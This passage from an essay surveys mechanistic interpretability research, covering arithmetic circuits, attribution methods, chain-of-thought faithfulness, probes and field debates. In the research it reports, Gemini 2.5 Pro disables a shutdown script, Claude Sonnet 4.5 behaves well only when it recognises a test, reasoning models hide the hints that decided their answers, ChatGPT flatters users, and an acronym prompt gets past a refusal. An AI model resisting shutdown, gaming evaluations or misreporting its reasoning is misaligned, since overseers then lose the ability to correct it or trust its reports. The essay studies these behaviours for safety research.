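| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3 8B and 70B | Four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama | In Llama-3 8B, the circuit scores 96%, and 91% of its top neurons fit a heuristic |

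The percentages measure different things. The 96% measures whether the chosen parts are enough, and would be the same even if every heuristic were mislabelled. It compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even when it ranks a wrong answer slightly higher. The 91% depends on how many heuristics the researchers defined and how closely a neuron has to match one.

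### Do the accounts conflict?

The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron's input from the T = 10 circle is cos(2π(a+b−5)/10). This input is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron responds only to sums that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading a helix, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, and it could serve the same function as Haiku's last-digit path. The slower T = 100 circle could similarly support rules about the size of the sum.

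*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers shouldn't expect a network to have one true decomposition, since different levels of description serve different purposes. This seems right for a single neuron that researchers can describe by either its wave or its rule. But it doesn't settle whether the model first builds a shared representation of the sum and then reads it, as Kantamneni and Tegmark claim, or whether many neurons independently raise the right answer's score, because these two claims predict different results. If there is a shared representation, replacing it with the one for another sum should change what all the later neurons do.

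Published evidence favours a shared representation in GPT-J, where a helix for the sum has a strong causal effect. The effect is weaker in Llama-3.1 8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to its different kind of MLP. They focused on GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues focused on Llama-3 8B, so the choice of model may explain part of the disagreement.

A collection of heuristics can also be exact if it covers every case, as in Othello. The models' mistakes are stronger evidence that they add imperfectly. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, while Llama-3.1 8B got 98%. Nikankin and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in Llama-3 8B and found that the prompts it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer. So the model had the relevant heuristics, but they didn't contribute enough to the right answer.

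Transformers can learn a more orderly method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger network, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied circuits for both operations. Training on general text puts less pressure on a model to develop such a method, since arithmetic is only a small part of what it must predict.

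### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the common philosophical view that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding by the mechanism behind each. The table's last column lists results that should count against each grade.

| Grade | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature responds to many descriptions of a thing, responds most strongly to that thing, and affects the output | The feature is inactive on some ordinary descriptions, or the model ignores it on normal inputs |
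| State of the world | The model connects features into facts and updates them as things change, as in Othello | Editing a fact changes one answer but leaves others that depend on it unchanged |
| Principled | A compact circuit replaces many memorised cases, as in modular addition | Accuracy falls on new inputs to which the same principle applies, or other mechanisms override the circuit |

The highest grade of understanding seems too easy to reach. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the modular addition circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it relies on true trigonometric identities and unifies many facts. A pocket calculator also applies a compact principle to every sum it can hold, and few people would say it understands arithmetic. The network discovered its principle while engineers gave the calculator one, but if that difference matters, two identical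 circuits could differ in understanding because of their histories. It may be better to say that a general mechanism is necessary for understanding a principle, and that using it for varied purposes is further evidence of understanding.

A model can also have a concept and fail to use it. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Separate groups of features each promoted part of the word, and together they produced it without the model first representing the whole word. The model has features for bombs that help trigger a refusal when someone asks about bombs directly. Here the word it spelled was not connected to those features at first, and the model began to answer before it refused.

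Beckmann and Queloz call this situation a "motley mix" and consider it the main limit on their own claim. They cite work on logical inference that found a circuit that handles the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content outweigh it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sound absurd. People have the same weakness, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding their shortcuts and looking for a few principles that explain a lot. Anyone who relies on a model therefore needs to know both that it has a good circuit and how often that circuit determines the answer.

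### Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

In the network that adds modulo 113, a general method replaced the memorised sums during training. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar replacement in Pythia-6.9B and didn't find one. Heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic accuracy in the earliest version they studied that was good at arithmetic, and the final set developed gradually after that. A larger model didn't seem to use a different kind of mechanism either. In both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3, disabling the neurons behind the heuristics relevant to a sum reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of irrelevant neurons.

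Results from 2026 are mixed. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* reports that Llama-3.1 8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for sums, months and weekdays, which is a sign of generality. But the carry that Sutter and colleagues examined in the same model was probably a parasite feature, so the model's high accuracy is not evidence that it uses the school method. Neither study compares models of different sizes.

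Newer models do much better on problems with unfamiliar rules, so Beckmann and Queloz's description of such problems as a weakness of language models is out of date. They cite the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. As early as December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on non-public puzzles from the first version, and 87.5% when it used far more computation. These scores are hard to explain by memorisation, but the gap between them shows how much the result depended on computation. A model that reasons in writing can also carry out a general procedure one line at a time, while each line comes from the same kinds of heuristics as before.

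Researchers could test whether larger models learn a more general method of addition by training models of several sizes on the same data and tracing how each one adds without writing out steps. If larger models do learn one, their errors should not depend on which heuristics a sum activates, and they should still add correctly when the numbers are longer than any in the training data.

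## What opening the network adds to cheaper explanations

In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months working out how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, carries out a single task. They found a group of parts that seemed to do it, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) cite the study in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* as a reason to doubt that such work is worthwhile. The doubt is fair, because other kinds of explanation take minutes. Finding a mechanism is worth months of work only if it reveals something researchers couldn't have learned faster another way.

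### Marking the important parts of the input

An input attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. The simplest kind for images is a saliency map, which uses the gradient to brighten the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. Attributions are quick to compute and sometimes enough. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used one to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

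Some saliency maps have little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps made from plain gradients did, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, known for its crisp outlines, hardly changed, although the network could no longer recognise anything. The method probably traces edges in the picture, whatever the network has learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in treating this as a failure of saliency maps in general, since some of the methods passed.

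SHAP, a popular method for data in tables, has a different weakness. It adds an input's features one at a time to a baseline, records how much each one changes the output f, and averages over every order in which they could arrive:

score of feature i = average over orders of [ f(features up to and including i) − f(features before i) ]

Suppose two models approve loans (1) or refuse them (0). Model A requires both a steady income and savings, while Model B accepts either.

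| Applicant has | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 |
| Savings only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For an applicant with both features, whichever feature is added second contributes 1 in Model A, and whichever is added first contributes 1 in Model B. Each feature therefore scores ½ in both models. But if the applicant lost her savings, Model A would refuse the loan and Model B would still approve it. The European ruling on credit assessments suggested telling customers how far different data would have changed the result, and these scores don't contain that information.

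Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their result covers SHAP, integrated gradients and other methods that share two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and each feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for the separate models. If the models can be reasonably complex, such a method may do no better than guessing when used to predict whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

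For example, if a model's only input is x, and its output is 10 at x = 3 and 4 on average, the score of x has to be 6 whether the output is rising or falling at that point.

Running the model again at x = 3.1 would settle the matter, and one more run would also distinguish the two loan models. So the weaknesses of attributions are often a reason to experiment more with the input, which still takes much less work than tracing a mechanism. Opening the network becomes worthwhile when there are too many possible inputs to try, or when the question is how the model combines its inputs.

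### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes a good use of it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down partway through. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. To test this explanation, the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. They didn't need access to the model's activations to form or test the explanation.

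Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, object to skipping the second step. They set four conditions for written reasoning to be a faithful explanation:

- Each step is causally relevant, so changing it can change the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning, rather than on something the model leaves out.
- The reasoning is complete, in that it includes all the critical causes.
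- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the task, such as logic or law.

They first say soundness is not strictly required, then list it among four necessary conditions. Dropping the soundness condition seems better, because a model could reason badly and still report that reasoning faithfully.

In one example, a model starts with a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm and works out that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the line. The earlier steps are still correct, but the answer no longer depends on them.

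In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model's reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, which included a user's opinion and information in the metadata. Chua and Evans ran a similar test.

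| Study | Model | Hint mentioned when it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning | 7% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

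DeepSeek-R1 has two quite different rates in this table, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. It also depends on the classifier used to measure it. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean very little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is probably real. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did.

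A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the model. The hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of them, in the reasoning alone in 55.4%, and in the answer alone in 0.5%. These figures come from a keyword search, which is a generous test because it counts a sentence like "the user thinks it is C" even if the model never admits that the hint decided its answer.

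These tests find the influence of a hint by removing it, so they don't require opening the network. Tracing the mechanism also shows how the hint affects the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues' work in which a model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, the exact value needed to reach 4. Its attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. Changing the hint to 3 and checking whether the model then wrote a cosine of 0.6 would have taken less work and been nearly as convincing.

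The case for opening the network is stronger when a model takes a shortcut that leaves no trace in its text. Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, for example, was consistent but wrong. Barez and colleagues think that only methods that examine the internals can detect such shortcuts. They also suggest why one chain of sentences can't cover everything a model does. A transformer may reach √144 = 12 by recall and by calculation at the same time, in which case deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from its written reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. On harder problems, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, and those steps are then more likely to be part of what causes it.

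Many researchers don't check whether a model's chain-of-thought reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning by the claims in their abstracts and other excerpts. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument relied on the reasoning being faithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers, a small sample.

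Written reasoning can be a useful warning sign even when it is incomplete, because it only has to correlate with the behaviour being monitored. Its usefulness may change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Explaining from the training objective

Knowing how a language model learned is enough to predict some of its mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better when the task is common in internet text and when the right answer is a likely string of words, because models learn by predicting the next word in that text. They expected this even for tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

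One such task is decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. A shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png", and a shift of 2 turns it into "ecv". The two are equally easy in principle, but the shift of 13 is far more common online, and GPT-4 was much better at it. GPT-4 was also right 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

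Bayes' rule shows how a preference for likely text can override the evidence:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) · P(answer)

Suppose a model's imperfect decoding gives the right sentence a weight of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, but the wrong sentence is 20 times as common. Multiplying each weight by the sentence's relative frequency gives 0.9 and 2, so the model gives the right sentence a probability of only 31%. If it decoded perfectly, the weights would be 1 and 0, and the frequency of the sentences wouldn't matter.

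The cipher scores are now out of date. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason. It did much better, though its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely. Later models have also had far more reinforcement learning, so their training to predict internet text explains less of what they do.

Explaining behaviour by the training objective has produced predictions that could have failed, and it covers many tasks at once, which no circuit does. But it doesn't identify the mechanism. The networks that learned the "clock" and the "pizza" had the same objective and task but added in different ways. A researcher who knew only the objective could not have predicted which would fail when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle.

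### Models that are readable from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on explaining a black box, because people can use a model simple enough to read. One of her example models predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, for anyone with more than three, and for no one else. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as the 137-variable risk tool mentioned earlier.

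Rudin also argues that explaining a black box afterwards is either unreliable or unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong about one person in ten, while one that always matches could replace the model. This argument is convincing for models of tables with a few dozen columns. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour of a language model, because an explanation of how the model adds can't replace the model for translation.

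Nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that holds a conversation, so for language the closest equivalent is a network that learns under constraints. The best example so far is the weight-sparse transformers from an earlier section. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the complete circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. This is a much cleaner explanation than the 26 heads in the Mary and John example.

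The obstacle is the cost of training such models. Nanda's team sees no sign that it will fall enough to make the most capable systems this way, and Barez and colleagues agree that scaling them up is impractical for now. They add that a readable network wouldn't automatically describe its own reasoning faithfully, although researchers could more easily detect an unfaithful description. Rudin's advice is therefore best where a simple model performs as well as a complex one, and people should try the simple model before trying to explain the complex one.

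### Detection and control

If understanding a model's internals is useful, it should help with practical tasks more than methods that skip the understanding. Nanda's team tested this in March 2025 on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe flags a prompt when

w · h + b > 0

where h is an activation vector and the weights w and b come from labelled examples. The alternative makes the same kind of decision from only a few features of a sparse autoencoder, so that a person can read what it relies on. The team expected the readable version to cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

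Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were missing from its training data. Probes on a few features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training an autoencoder specifically on chat data closed about half the gap. The remaining gap may be partly because the dictionaries discard information, as with the missing London boroughs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports similarly poor results from using autoencoders to make models forget things, and says the team moved its effort elsewhere.

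The winning probe doesn't describe a mechanism either, but flagging prompts requires only a reliable correlation.

*AxBench* (2025), by a team at Stanford, compared ways of steering a model, that is, making it bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present (c), whether the answer followed the user's instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

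score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A rating of 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0, as when a model praises the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for a pasta recipe. For steering a model towards a concept, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and autoencoder features were far behind. For detecting a concept, the best method was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes the steering ranking.

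Prompting easily outperforms methods that use a model's internals when the goal is to make the model talk about bridges. It is less useful against behaviour that depends on the model treating its prompts as suspicious, and this is where methods that use the internals have had their clearest success.

### A safety test that stopped working

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between their activations as a direction for "this is a test":

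v = h(test) − h(ordinary use)

Subtracting a multiple of v from the model's activations during the tests raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. This showed, before release, that the tests had been measuring the model's ability to recognise them as tests.

The 8% is an uncertain estimate of how the model would behave in ordinary use because, as Nanda's team warns, an intervention like this can have side effects that look like the hidden behaviour. The team also reports that several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave any worse. Explaining why only some directions change the behaviour would require something closer to a mechanism.

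Reverse engineering also contributed little to the success. Autoencoders did no better than the direction from two prompts, and nobody had to trace how the model recognises a test. For the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Nanda's team used an even simpler method, reading transcripts from the model's training. In some, the model showed awareness of being tested, and in one it wrote "My trust in reality is fading."

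Autoencoders have done better at finding things that nobody thought to look for. They helped teams uncover a hidden objective in the blind audits, and researchers also used them to find that models represent whether they have information about a named person. Nanda's team thinks that collecting examples and training a probe usually works better when the question is already clear.

The compact proofs provide assurance about small networks, but they don't scale. A probe or a steered test adds evidence about a large model, as another round of ordinary testing would, but it doesn't provide assurance.

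### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, can't explain its reasoning. Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for directions in its activations that separate the lines of play it prefers from inferior ones. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, and if it reflected something more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

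Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. This is unusual evidence for interpretability, because the people who received the explanation could do something they couldn't do before.

But the study had no control group. Grandmasters might also improve after studying AlphaZero's best moves in positions chosen without using its activations, and comparing the two groups would show what the activations contributed. The directions also capture information AlphaZero has about a position, but not how it computes that information.

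### What the field should aim for

Researchers make different recommendations based on much the same results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for an ambitious approach in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power and its vulnerability to jailbreaks. His main argument is that behavioural tests are unreliable when they test for deception. He would bet on such a scan within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He admits that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value.

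Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse transformers at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to using a debugger after a long time relying on print statements, and discovering how many assumptions were wrong. He also expects future systems to be very different from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. He thinks progress is measurable because the strictest tests researchers can devise give every existing method a score of exactly zero. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a critic could equally take the zero as a sign that the goal is out of reach. A first milestone might be a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

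One reader of Gao's essay replied that nobody could hold all the detail of such a system in mind. The reader argued that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. If Gao would accept answers that are only more robust, the reader saw little difference between that goal and the pragmatic approach.

Nanda's team wants each project to start from a "proxy task", such as extracting a hidden goal from a model, that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards making future AI safe. The team regrets much of its 2024 work on autoencoders, when it improved the accuracy of reconstructions without knowing what accuracy would be good enough. It doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but thinks such work should face the same practical tests. The team also says it no longer believes that examining internals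 is inherently more rigorous than studying behaviour.

A commenter on the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. This is a serious objection to requiring a practical benefit from every project. It is weaker against the team's actual advice, because the team would let researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period and would count a successful prediction as a result.

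Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field has been studying networks at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't track every molecule, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of single neurons. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture its behaviour. Simplifying would lose the rare cases in particular, where much of the danger lies. They would scale down mechanistic work and start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can amplify or suppress to change a model's behaviour.

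Their argument from size works against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but one behaviour can still have a short explanation. The circuit for closing quotation marks provides one, although it comes from a network trained to have such circuits. Their record of failures also includes saliency maps, which are a different kind of method. The point about rare cases is much harder to answer, as the uninformative attribution graph for Haiku's scrambled request showed.

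In practice, the sceptics and the pragmatists are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. The direction that repaired the test of Sonnet 4.5 is the sort of tool Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and it is also the pragmatists' favourite example. Neither group objects to opening the network, but both disagree with Gao and Amodei about whether tracing the steps of a computation is likely to yield anything that directions and probes can't. Gao would judge progress in the meantime by stricter tests of whether an explanation is true, whereas Nanda's team would judge it by success at a task. Time also matters to Nanda's team, which wants results within about ten years and especially values work that could produce them in two to five.

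Christopher Potts of Stanford dismissed Cammarata's essay on neurons as a hunch, but he defends the field as a whole in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that biologists study far messier systems than neural networks without getting discouraged. He also gives examples of analysis that led to better models, such as the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design new architectures that handle long texts efficiently.

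On safety, though, Potts concedes that he has no success story. His example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses the same update to argue that companies need to see inside their models, because OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. But Goodfire sells interpretability, and Potts notes that people noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. He wrote this shortly before the audit of Sonnet 4.5, in which such a test did begin to fail.

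Demand for usable results has since grown. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues (2026) among several recent calls for interpretability to contribute more to model evaluation and practical applications. To show such a contribution convincingly, a team with access to a model's internals would probably have to find a fault like the ChatGPT update's flattery before release, when a second team with the same budget but only the model's outputs had missed it.
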